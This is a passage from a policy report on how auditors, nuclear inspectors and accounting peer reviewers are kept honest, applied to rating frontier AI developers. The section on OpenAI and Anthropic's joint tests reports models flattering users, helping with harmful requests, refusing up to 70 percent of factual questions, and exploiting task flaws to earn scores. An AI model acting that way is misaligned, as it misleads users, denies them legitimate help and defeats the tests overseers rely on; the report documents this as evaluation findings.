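Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The difference came mainly from water pollution, and the small change in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the effect look larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap.

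The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. An honest report gave a plant little reason to clean up if the board was unlikely to punish it.

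Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the gross cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the gross benefit at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because they had to assume how much harm each unit of pollution does.

### What the experiment can and cannot credit

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the random assignment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately.

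Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment. Nor did it come from auditors earning more overall, since that would have affected their work under both systems.

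There is also tentative evidence about two of the parts, the bonus and the backchecks. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomly choose who received it, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Some firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent backcheck there, which tentatively suggests that the checks mattered.

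Duflo and colleagues argue that checks on auditors, random assignment and adequate fees work only in combination. An auditor who faces no checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency will attract customers despite the checks. And a randomly assigned auditor will skimp on the audit if the fee does not cover its cost.

Gujarat adopted most of the package. 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, reports that in 2012 the board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecking by academic auditors, and that it introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* also lists random assignment and rechecking among the new rules. Neither source mentions the accuracy bonus. The experiment lasted only two years, and in the longer run auditors could learn to collude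 with the people who check them.

INPO already has two of the four features. A utility cannot choose its evaluators, and its dues do not depend on what they write. The other two, repeat checks and a bonus for accuracy, would be harder to copy. A college can measure the same chimney ten days later, and if the auditor's figures are consistently much lower, somebody has probably cheated. If a second team disagreed with INPO about the quality of a plant's leaders, it would be hard to say which was right, and therefore hard to decide who had earned the bonus.

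### Capture in finance and nuclear power

An assessor can come to serve the companies it assesses even if nobody pays for a particular rating, which is called capture. Taylor and Wolak compare how capture affected the regulation of finance and nuclear power.

Taylor and Wolak's main example of regulatory capture is Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that bought and guaranteed mortgages. Drawing on a book by Gretchen Morgenson and Joshua Rosner, they describe how it found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives, made campaign contributions, and paid famous economists for work that played down its risks. It also persuaded officials to have critical reports rewritten. In return it got favourable regulation and protection from competition, which brought it $2 billion in excess profits, according to a 1996 Congressional Budget Office study. It later guaranteed large numbers of mortgages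 that were likely to default. Taylor and Wolak suspect that the big banks also captured their regulators, but admit that hard evidence is missing.

They give two main reasons why nuclear power did better. First, a country can get its electricity from other sources, so a bad accident could close the whole nuclear industry, which gives utilities a reason to restrain one another. Banks have less to fear from a rival's recklessness because governments consider them too essential to abandon. Second, when regulators set electricity prices, an owner could not earn much by taking extra risks.

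The second reason has weakened as more plants sell power in open markets. In the early 2010s, a nuclear plant's running costs were about $15 per megawatt-hour and average wholesale prices were $50 to $60, but prices in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. After running costs, a 1,250-megawatt reactor would earn about $50,000 an hour at a price of $55 and about $3.7 million an hour at the Texas peak. At peak prices, an owner would have a strong reason to delay a shutdown even when a suspect pump ought to be examined.

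The comparison is weak evidence that INPO has avoided capture. It rests mainly on the absence of another major American accident, and if such accidents are as rare as official estimates suggest, a lenient INPO could easily have had the same record. Capture would also be harder to see at INPO, which grades plants in private, than at the NRC. In a formal NRC licensing case, the commission must base its decision on evidence from public hearings, where opponents can question witnesses, and a court can review the result.

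Removing the industry's money would not fully prevent inflated ratings, since even the NRC, which a plant cannot dismiss, overrated Maine Yankee. Staff also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff make such moves, and limits on selling other services to an audited company. It accepts that different safeguards may be needed because there are few experts. INPO, which borrows many of its evaluators from the utilities, faces a similar shortage.

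### Too strict and too expensive?

Devanney makes the opposite complaint. He considers INPO far better than the NRC at finding real problems, but argues that without competition it has become bloated and obsessed with paperwork. He notes that INPO's chief executive never mentioned cost in 36 pages of testimony to Congress in 2019. In his view, INPO treats any release of radiation as intolerable because American courts might award enormous damages even for a release that would do little harm.

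Devanney says a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability premium. He gives no source, but the claim is plausible. INPO's 2007 budget of $81.6 million, divided among about 66 sites, comes to $1.2 million each, close to the $1.1 million average premium for a one-reactor site in 2025. Either amount is little more than a day's revenue for a large reactor. Utilities probably spend more on the staff time and equipment needed to satisfy INPO. One reader replied to Devanney that his plant would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when it had good reason.

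A monopoly rater could easily become too strict. People would blame INPO for failing to prevent an accident, but few would notice an unnecessary procedure, and a utility that objects cannot switch to another rater. Devanney also thinks the large utilities that control INPO do not want new competitors. These utilities can spread the cost of a demanding programme over many reactors, which a newcomer with only one reactor cannot do.

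On the other hand, the utilities that pay these costs also elect INPO's board and could cut its budget. INPO's demands have not kept plants from running either. American reactors produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 percent in 2010. INPO probably has not crippled the industry, then, but some of its requirements may still not be worth their cost. Devanney does not estimate how much each requirement reduces the risk of an accident, which we would need to know to judge that.

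He would replace INPO with competing inspectors who report to the insurers. That would introduce the same weakness that the sinkings of the Erika and the Prestige exposed in the shipping system.

INPO could also be too strict in demanding a lot of paperwork from every plant, yet too lenient in hesitating to give a powerful member a bad grade. Neither lower dues nor harsher grades would fix both problems.

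### Have INPO's grades drifted upward?

Around 2010, 80 to 90 percent of sites had a 1 or a 2. That looks generous, but grades from a single period cannot show whether grades had risen over time. No site has received a 5 since the late 1980s, which may be because INPO became reluctant to use the lowest grade or because the worst plants improved or closed.

Plants did improve on other measures. Taylor and Wolak cite research on an INPO performance index that combines figures such as electricity output, unplanned losses of output and automatic shutdowns. Its average almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. If grades rose over the same period, at least part of the rise was probably deserved. But the index cannot replace the grades, because it leaves out much of what evaluators judge, such as leadership. It also rewards high output, which owners had their own financial reasons to pursue.

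To detect rating inflation, a researcher would need each plant's grades over many years and measures of safety that do not depend on INPO's judgment. They could then check whether a plant with the same number of shutdowns and equipment failures got a better grade in 2020 than in 1995. Even that could mislead if INPO had changed its standards in the meantime. If the standards had risen, a steady grade would mean that the plant had improved. Experienced evaluators could help by regrading old reports without knowing the year or the original grade.

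INPO keeps the grades confidential, so outsiders cannot run these tests without its cooperation. They cannot tell whether a 1 means the same today as it did thirty years ago, or how much of any improvement in grades reflects safer plants rather than more lenient evaluators. NEIL is better placed to find out, because it sees both the grades and its members' losses. If grading has become more lenient, some plants may be getting a discount for a 1 when their performance would once have earned a 2.

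## Leniency and harshness when competitors rate each other

INPO's review teams mix its own staff with people from several companies, so no utility grades another on its own. In a small AI pool, two developers could easily end up rating each other. They could then trade generous grades, or one could mark the other down to win its customers.

### A rating game for two companies

Suppose companies A and B rate each other every year, and both deserve a middling grade. A lenient grade cuts the rated company's contribution to the pool by $10 million, a harsh one raises it by $10 million, and an honest one leaves it unchanged. A false grade in either direction costs the rater $2 million on average, because somebody may expose it.

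If the companies serve separate markets, there are no other transfers between them. If they compete, a harsh grade also moves customers worth $20 million from the company that receives it to the company that gave it. The table shows A's gain or loss for one year in millions of dollars.

| Market | A's grade for B | B is lenient | B is honest | B is harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Lenient | +8 | −2 | −12 |
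| Separate | Honest | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Separate | Harsh | +8 | −2 | −12 |
| Shared | Lenient | +8 | −2 | −32 |
| Shared | Honest | +10 | 0 | −30 |
| Shared | Harsh | +28 | +18 | −12 |

In separate markets, A does best in any single year by grading honestly, whatever B does. But the two companies grade each other repeatedly, and each earns $8 million a year if both are lenient and nothing if both are honest. They can sustain leniency without an explicit agreement if each starts with a generous grade and returns permanently to honest grading if the other stops being generous.

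Let *S* be the saving from a lenient grade, *c* the cost of giving one, and *d* the value today of a dollar next year. Continued leniency is worth (*S* − *c*) / (1 − *d*) to each company. A company that breaks the truce earns *S* once and nothing afterwards. Leniency is therefore stable when

*d* ≥ *c* / *S*.

Here *c* / *S* is 0.2, so the truce holds unless the companies care very little about the future. A larger discount for a good grade makes the truce easier to keep, while a higher cost for a false grade makes it harder. If the cost exceeds the saving, the companies do not gain from leniency.

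In a shared market, A's best choice in any single year is to be harsh. If both companies are harsh, each loses $12 million, since the customers they take from each other cancel out. The threat of that outcome can still keep both lenient, but only if *d* is at least 0.5. At exactly that value, staying lenient is worth $16 million to A. Turning harsh earns A $28 million at once but leads to later losses with a present value of $12 million, which nets the same $16 million.

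Competitors find it harder to keep rating each other honestly than leniently. Under the same threat of permanent harshness, honest rating lasts only if *d* is at least 0.6, because honest companies have less to lose when cooperation ends. Competition therefore doesn't reliably prevent leniency. It may lead patient companies to overrate each other, and companies that are short of money or expect to pull ahead soon to rate their rivals harshly.

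When INPO began, most utilities were regional monopolies, so a bad grade for a plant in Pennsylvania brought no customers to a utility in Texas. Utilities also had little reason to be lenient, because an accident at one plant could hurt them all and a good grade saved little on insurance. Some now have more reason to grade harshly, because their plants compete in the same wholesale markets.

Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers and compete for staff, investors and government contracts. If a bad safety grade became known, a bank choosing between two AI models could switch to the rival's within weeks, which gives developers a reason to rate each other harshly. Some ways of setting pool contributions would give them another. Like the utilities, developers have a shared interest in preventing a disaster at any one company, because it could bring strict regulation on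 all of them, but that loss is uncertain, while losing a contract hurts a company immediately.

### When accountants reviewed each other

American accounting firms reviewed one another's work for decades, and their published opinions can be used to test for both biases. After scandals in the 1970s, the profession regulated itself through the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A firm that audited public companies needed a peer review every three years. It could ask the AICPA for a review team, use an association of firms, or choose another firm to review it. The AICPA banned pairs of firms from reviewing each other.

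*The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) studied 1,001 of these reviews from 1997 to 2003. In 914 of them, the reviewed firm had chosen another firm to review it. Reviewers interviewed staff and checked a sample of files, then issued an opinion on the firm's quality controls.

| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% |
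| Favourable, with at least one significant weakness | 507 | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse, for serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% |

Only 4.1 percent of firms received one of the two bad opinions, yet clients behaved as if the opinions were informative. Opinions did not predict client changes in the year before publication, and clients responded only to faults they could not have seen for themselves. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have clients that had faced action over misleading accounts from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. This is weaker evidence, because the SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate.

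Opinions can rank firms correctly and still be too generous to all of them. Hilary and Lennox also found that reviewers gave less favourable opinions to competitors. They counted two firms as competitors if they were located near each other or were both national firms. The association was about twice as strong when "near" meant within 50 miles as when it meant within 150. Competitors may have exaggerated faults, or other reviewers may have overlooked them. Hilary and Lennox worry more about the second. They read the reviewed firms' replies to the AICPA and found that no firm disputed its review, which suggests that competitors reported real weaknesses and that some rivalry made reviewers more careful.

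*Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation* (Anantharaman, 2012) gives more direct evidence of leniency. After the Enron scandal, Congress replaced peer review of these audits with inspections by a new public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Anantharaman compared the peer reviews and PCAOB reports of the same audit firms. The peer reviews tended to be more favourable than the later PCAOB reports when firms chose their own reviewers or when the reviewers probably had earlier ties to them. Stricter PCAOB inspectors alone would not explain this, because the gap should then have appeared whoever chose the reviewer. But some firms may also have changed between the peer review and the inspection.

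Deloitte & Touche's review of its rival Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, did most to discredit the programme. Andersen announced in early January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, that Deloitte had given it a favourable opinion, and it collapsed within months. Hilary and Lennox left Andersen out of their sample because its review ended as the scandal was unfolding.

Deloitte's opinion does not prove that the two firms had traded favours. Reviewers looked at samples, and the AICPA did not let them test audits that were the subject of lawsuits, so a peer review could miss the audit that had gone wrong. The two firms were also direct competitors, and competitors were usually tougher reviewers. But each of the five giant accounting firms needed a reviewer that understood an equally large business, so it had only four to choose from. The board that oversaw the programme said in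 2002 that people had come to see it as "clubby".

Public inspection also had a drawback. The PCAOB publishes criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, whereas the AICPA published peer reviewers' opinions when they were finished. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that clients did not treat the PCAOB's reports as useful signals of audit quality, and that peer reviews became less informative after their scope narrowed. A research summary on an LSE blog concludes that investors and audit committees seem to find neither kind of report helpful.

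### Sabotage in experiments

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, tested what happens when people can gain by marking others down. They paid participants to prepare letters and address envelopes by hand. Some earned a fixed amount for each envelope, while others also competed for a bonus for the highest producer. In some sessions, participants judged one another's output, so a worker who wanted the bonus could undercount a rival's envelopes or call them sloppy.

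The contest made people work harder without these peer judgments, but with them, competitors sabotaged one another more than people on the fixed rate did, and they worked less because they expected unfair marks. The same could happen in a liability pool. If a developer expects its rivals to grade it badly whatever it does, it has less reason to pay for better safeguards.

*Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game*, by Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), used a task closer to judging safety practice, because quality was partly a matter of opinion. Participants drew pictures on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed each other's work. In the competitive version, participants accepted into the same exhibition split a prize, so each additional acceptance reduced the others' share.

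Competition produced more varied pictures, but also more unfair reviews and less agreement among reviewers. Competing reviewers rejected more work, both good and bad, and the pictures they accepted were no better on average, according to 23,627 online ratings by outsiders. A pool could likewise give tougher grades every year without getting better at identifying the less safe companies.

Both experiments offered small prizes to participants who did not represent companies. Frontier developers would have far more money at stake, but they would also have lawyers, reputations to protect and the expectation of dealing with each other for years. The experiments are better evidence that a motive for sabotage can distort peer judgments than of how large the distortion would be in a pool.

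### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of peer assessment. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results on the same day in August. They tested the models through the ordinary developer interface and relaxed some external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. Neither company inspected the other's training, security or management.

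In Anthropic's account, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, models trained to reason before answering, to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers expected to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, flattering or agreeing with users too readily.

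OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions, but they were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

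Neither company simply praised itself. Both reports found weaknesses in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which is somewhat reassuring because the companies used different tests. But no premium, licence or ranking depended on the results, and the companies showed each other their findings before publication, so each could correct mistakes or ask for softer wording. The exercise therefore does not show how the companies would grade each other if money were at stake.

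The tests by Bowman and colleagues provide better evidence of unintentional bias. Many of them ran on software built for Claude. OpenAI's models had to use tools in an unfamiliar format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 percent of all transcripts. A Claude model also scored most of the conversations. It usually was not told which model it was scoring, but it could still have favored a familiar style.

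OpenAI had a similar problem with its automatic grader, which made mistakes about every model but more often about the Claude models, because it tended to count a tactful refusal as a failure. After checking many cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on one set of tests. Without those checks, an honest rater would have scored its rival too low by accident. In a pool, the rival could easily have taken the mistake for sabotage and retaliated.

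Shortly after their joint safety tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica.com's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* (2025). A rater needs detailed access to find faults, and a competitor can use the same access to improve its own product.

In 2026 the companies discussed a legally binding agreement to repeat the tests. Under the proposed terms reported in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, each would get access to the other's commercial models and keep none of the other's data. The Chinese news service 华尔街见闻 adds that the deal excluded unreleased models, which a developer may already be using internally. Mint described the talks as continuing, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to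 Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the companies dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. The other accounts rely on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, whose headline also suggests that the companies never signed. No results from a second round have appeared.

### Making false grades harder

A pool could bar its members from rating their rivals. This would remove the direct motives for leniency and harshness, but in a pool of five to eight frontier developers nearly every member is a rival, so few or no peers would be left to do it. The pool would have to hire permanent staff or use outside evaluators, and both are scarce.

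Outside evaluators can get better access than a competitor. OpenAI has agreed to give four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, this can include source code and training data, which the two developers did not offer each other. But outside evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic chose to work inside the company, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic.

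Random assignment prevents a company from choosing a friendly rater, as it did with auditors in Gujarat. However, the rater will sometimes lack the right expertise, and every member must be willing to accept any other member as its rater. Random assignment also works less well in a small group, where a company is more likely to be rating its own rater in the same year. If each company's rater is drawn at random from the other members, the chance of this is 25 percent with five members, 14 percent with eight and 1 percent with 100.

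The pool could forbid reciprocal ratings, as the AICPA did, but companies can also exchange favours over time. With five members, company A can expect to rate company B about once every four years. Three companies can also trade favours in a ring, with A rating B, B rating C and C rating A.

If every member rates every other, the pool can use a trimmed average, which discards the highest and lowest grades. Suppose a company deserves about 70 out of 100. Three honest raters give it 68, 70 and 72, and a hostile one gives it 20. The ordinary average is 57.5, but the trimmed average is 69, so one hostile rater does little harm.

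Two hostile raters out of four can still lower the average a lot. If they both give 20 while the others give 68 and 72, trimming the highest and lowest grades leaves 20 and 68, which average 44. With eight members, each receives seven grades, so two false ones count for less, but a group of three or four raters could still move the result. Trimming can also hide a real danger. A single evaluator may give a 20 because she is the only one who found a serious fault, and trimming would discard her grade just as it would a saboteur's.

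The pool could instead score raters against later independent checks and charge those who were consistently wrong. This would raise the cost of a false grade, *c* in the rating game, whether the grade was too lenient or too harsh. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) announced in December, could be one source of checks. It publishes results from 17 sets of tests across developers. Some of the tests measure how often a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it. For five recent Anthropic and OpenAI models, the rates ranged from 0.7 to 9.5 percent.

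Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers. A rater who praised a company's safeguards could lose credit if these tests later found them weak. But testing models reveals little about whether a company has good security or managers who listen to warnings. A pool would have to pay for separate checks on those and wait for the results before it could score anybody.

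A small pool would have few grades by which to judge each rater. Suppose all raters are fair and each grade is equally likely to be slightly too high or too low. In a pool of five, each rater grades the other four members once a year, so the chance that a particular rater's grades are all too low is 1 in 16. The chance that this happens to at least one of the five is about 28 percent. With eight members, it falls to about 6 percent. A small pool would therefore need several years of grades to distinguish bias from chance, and by then the raters and the standards may have changed.

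Economists and computer scientists have also designed rules under which a rater's report cannot affect its own result. *Sum of Us* (Alon and colleagues, 2011) studies how members of a group can choose the best among themselves. Its method splits the members at random into smaller groups, fixes how many winners each will have, and chooses each group's winners using only votes from outside that group. A member cannot improve its own chances by voting down a competitor, because its vote affects only who wins in other groups, and the number of winners there is fixed.

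Grading companies in separate groups makes the results somewhat less accurate. If a pool splits five companies into groups of two and three and gives one top grade in each, there is a 40 percent chance that the two best companies will be in the same group. One of them then misses the top grade, and a worse company gets the top grade in the other group. In a large pool with many top grades, random groups would be more alike and such mistakes would matter less. A pool that grades each member against a fixed standard avoids this problem because one company's top grade doesn't prevent another from getting one.

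However, none of these selection rules stops a rater from using a harsh report to hurt a competitor's business outside the pool. Even if the report cannot change the rater's own grade, it may win the rater the competitor's customers. The rater can also expect retaliation the next year. Keeping raters' names secret helps in a large group, but a developer with only four possible raters can often guess from the details of a critical report who wrote it.

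## Whether courts and the public can obtain confidential ratings

A pool can keep a rater's name from the other developers, but a judge can order the pool to hand over the rater's report. Suppose a report says that a developer's security staff warned managers twice about weak protection for its models, and that the managers did nothing. A year later, thieves copy a model and use it to shut down a hospital network. The report would be very strong evidence for the injured patients, because it suggests that the company knew about the danger. The risk that the report could be used this way gives the developer's employees a reason not to tell the rating team about the warnings.

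If a government agency has a copy of the report, anyone can request it under public records law. A person who sues can also demand it in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents. A rule that only lets an agency keep its own copy secret usually doesn't block that demand, but it can be blocked by a privilege, which is a legal rule that protects a document from discovery or from use as evidence.

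### INPO's reports in the NRC's files

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold confidential commercial or financial information that it received from somebody else. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer organization, used the Act to ask the NRC for INPO's reports on significant events at nuclear plants. These reports analyse failures and pass on the lessons, and are separate from the evaluations in which INPO grades a plant. INPO had given the NRC the event reports on the condition that it not release them without INPO's consent, and the NRC refused the request.

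The dispute lasted eight years. Under a 1974 ruling known as *National Parks*, information counted as confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or substantially harm the provider's competitive position. A federal appeals panel pointed out in 1987 that the NRC could order the utilities to produce the reports, so it would not lose the information if INPO stopped cooperating. Jackson (1990) ruled for the NRC a second time in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, but a second panel disagreed with his reasoning and asked for testimony from working-level employees about whether confidentiality made them more willing to talk to INPO.

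The full appeals court threw out that decision and changed the rule by seven votes to four. Buckley (1992) wrote for the majority in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The agency no longer had to show that publication would cause harm. The NRC could have demanded INPO's reports but had not, so the reports were voluntary and exempt from disclosure. The court therefore did not have to decide whether publication would have silenced the employees.

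Critical Mass argued that agencies and companies could keep information from the public by agreeing to leave its submission voluntary. It alleged that the NRC had planned much broader mandatory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system. Buckley replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, dissented. She objected that a company could make information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom. She also thought that the reports and the NRC's response to them would show the public how well the NRC was doing its job. Her second point applies to any regulator that relies on peer review, since outsiders can hardly judge that reliance without seeing what the regulator read.

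After the ruling, the Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) set out the two standards agencies now had to apply, one for information submitted voluntarily and one for information that was required. The Supreme Court made the distinction much less important in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about how much individual grocers received in food-aid payments. Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* describes the older test as one appeals courts had applied for decades. Six justices rejected it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption*.

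The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarizes the holding that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A report that a regulator demands can now qualify as easily as one that a company volunteers. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) notes that this could make some companies more willing to share information. The words "at least" leave open whether the assurance is essential, so a developer would be wise to get one in writing. Requesters still have one argument left, under a 2016 amendment that lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects.

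Some INPO evaluations are public. In response to a request about INPO's role, the NRC placed early-1980s evaluations of 13 plants in its public files, including 39 pages on the Hatch plant in Georgia and 52 on Sequoyah in Tennessee. They date from about the time when INPO still sent its reports to the whole industry. INPO could restrict later reports but not recall copies the NRC already had.

### Why a lawsuit is different

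An engineer who sued Northeast Utilities in Connecticut said the company had harassed him and forced him out for reporting safety concerns to the NRC. He wanted the internal documents the company had given the NRC during its investigation. The company cited *Critical Mass* and asked the judge to treat the documents as privileged.

In *Caccavale v. Northeast Utilities* (1994), the Connecticut Superior Court rejected the argument because the Freedom of Information Act governs what an agency must give the public, while the engineer was asking his opponent for papers that mattered to his own case. The judge also ruled that the company had lost any attorney-client privilege by giving the papers to the NRC, and would have lost it even if the law had required the disclosure. However, he ordered the engineer's side not to copy the documents and to return them after the case. The ruling is unpublished,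 comes from a trial court, and concerned a utility's own papers, not an INPO report. But its central distinction between public access and discovery is conventional, and a court hearing a claim against an AI developer would probably draw it too.

No published decision appears to settle whether an accident victim could obtain an INPO grade. Confidential assessments could also be used against a utility in a rate case, where a state commission decides what the utility may charge its customers. The commission can refuse to let the utility pass on costs that better management would have avoided, and a report that blames managers for a breakdown would be useful evidence for refusing. In 1997 the NRC answered a letter about the possible misuse of utilities' self-assessments in private lawsuits and rate proceedings, and saw no need for a new policy statement.

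Such routine disputes may discourage frankness more than the risk of a disaster does. Suppose a written criticism would add $500 million to a judgment after an accident that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected cost of writing it down is $50,000 a year. If the same criticism has a 1 in 20 chance each year of costing the company $10 million in an ordinary dispute, the expected cost from those disputes is $500,000 a year. For an AI developer, they could include claims by customers, shareholders or former employees.

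### The self-critical analysis privilege

American companies have tried for half a century to persuade judges to protect honest self-criticism. They rely on *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, which *The Self-critical Analysis Privilege in Employment Discrimination Cases* identifies as the first case to recognize the privilege. In 1970 a federal judge in Washington refused to give a malpractice plaintiff the minutes of meetings where hospital staff had reviewed a patient's death. He reasoned that doctors would not criticize a colleague constructively if their remarks could become accusations in court, and said he would order disclosure only in cases of exceptional necessity.

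Another court soon extended the privilege to employment cases. Lockheed-Georgia had appointed a team of employees to study its problems with equal opportunity, and workers suing the company for discrimination wanted the team's report. The judge protected the team's opinions but made the company hand over the facts and statistics the team had used. Courts that accept the privilege still generally protect opinions but not facts.

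Judges have disagreed about nearly every other aspect of the privilege. The law firm Snell & Wilmer (2014) describes one court that limited it to reports the government requires. Other courts have weighed whether the plaintiff could get the information elsewhere, how much the plaintiff would suffer without it, and whether disclosure would hinder an agency's investigation. In a private lawsuit in Florida, a federal judge let the owner of a contaminated site withhold retrospective assessments of its own compliance, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Reichhold Chemicals, Inc. v. Textron, Inc* (1995). Courts have been less willing to apply the privilege against the government. Nevas (1990), in *United States v. Dexter Corp*, records a magistrate's finding that it did not apply when the government sued under the Clean Water Act.

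The case that matters most for a peer rating is *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises*, a 1992 appeals court decision. An injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety meetings from before the accident. The court said that any privilege for self-critical analysis would apply only if the party seeking protection had critically analyzed itself, the public had a strong interest in the free flow of the information, discovery was likely to curtail that flow, and the document's owner had expected it to stay confidential and had kept it so. The court ordered disclosure because it doubted that the prospect of discovery would stop companies from holding routine safety reviews, which they have many other reasons to hold, including the wish to avoid accidents and lawsuits.

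The Supreme Court has not ruled on the self-critical analysis privilege, as Snell & Wilmer noted, but in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990) it unanimously declined to create a similar privilege for academic peer review. A professor who had been refused tenure alleged discrimination, and the university tried to keep her colleagues' confidential assessments from federal investigators. The justices accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought that others might respond by supporting their criticisms with specific examples.

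Later judges have mostly been unsympathetic to the privilege. Hedges, a federal magistrate judge in New Jersey, held in 1997 that federal common law contains no such privilege. The documents in his case included both a consultant's review of a bank and a report by the bank's own loan committee, so using an outside reviewer does not guarantee a company better treatment. Johnston (2017), in *Lund v. City of Rockford et al*, called the privilege moribund. *What's Good for the Goose* contrasts the courts' treatment of it with the deliberative process privilege, which protects frank advice within government. Companies make much the same argument about candour as officials do, but with far less success.

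### Protection by statute

Legislatures have been more willing than judges to protect safety reviews, though the laws protect different things. Every state protects hospital peer review to some extent. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 adds a federal privilege for safety material that hospitals and doctors prepare for an approved "patient safety organization" and report to it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects the PCAOB's inspection files on audit firms. Federal aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promise confidentiality to airlines and pilots who volunteer safety information.

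| System | What the law protects | What a plaintiff may still obtain | What happens when somebody shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital peer review | Usually the committee's records and discussions | The patient's medical record and witnesses' own knowledge of events | Varies by state |
| Patient Safety Act | Reports to a patient safety organization, and its analysis | Medical records and documents the hospital keeps separately for other purposes | The privilege generally survives, but the Act has no specific permission for sharing to set premiums |
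| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Documents that the PCAOB receives, or that people prepare for it, in an inspection | The published part of the report and, in general, the audit firm's ordinary working papers | The PCAOB can share with the SEC and certain other authorities without losing protection |
| Voluntary aviation reports | The FAA's copy, against public release | The airline's own copy, unless a court recognizes a privilege | Giving a report to the FAA does not make the airline's copy privileged |

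All four leave the underlying facts open to discovery. A hospital can withhold its committee's opinion that a nurse gave the wrong dose, but the patient's lawyer can read the medication chart and question the nurse under oath. In an AI case, the equivalents would be test results, incident logs and the emails in which staff warned their managers. A victim with good lawyers could often reconstruct much of a rating from these, though it would be expensive.

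In aviation, a law that protects safety reports from public release does not necessarily protect them from discovery in a lawsuit. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal judge recognized a limited privilege for pilots' voluntary safety reports. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, another federal judge refused to recognize one. Congress had told the FAA to protect voluntary reports in its files but had not created a privilege that an airline could use in court.

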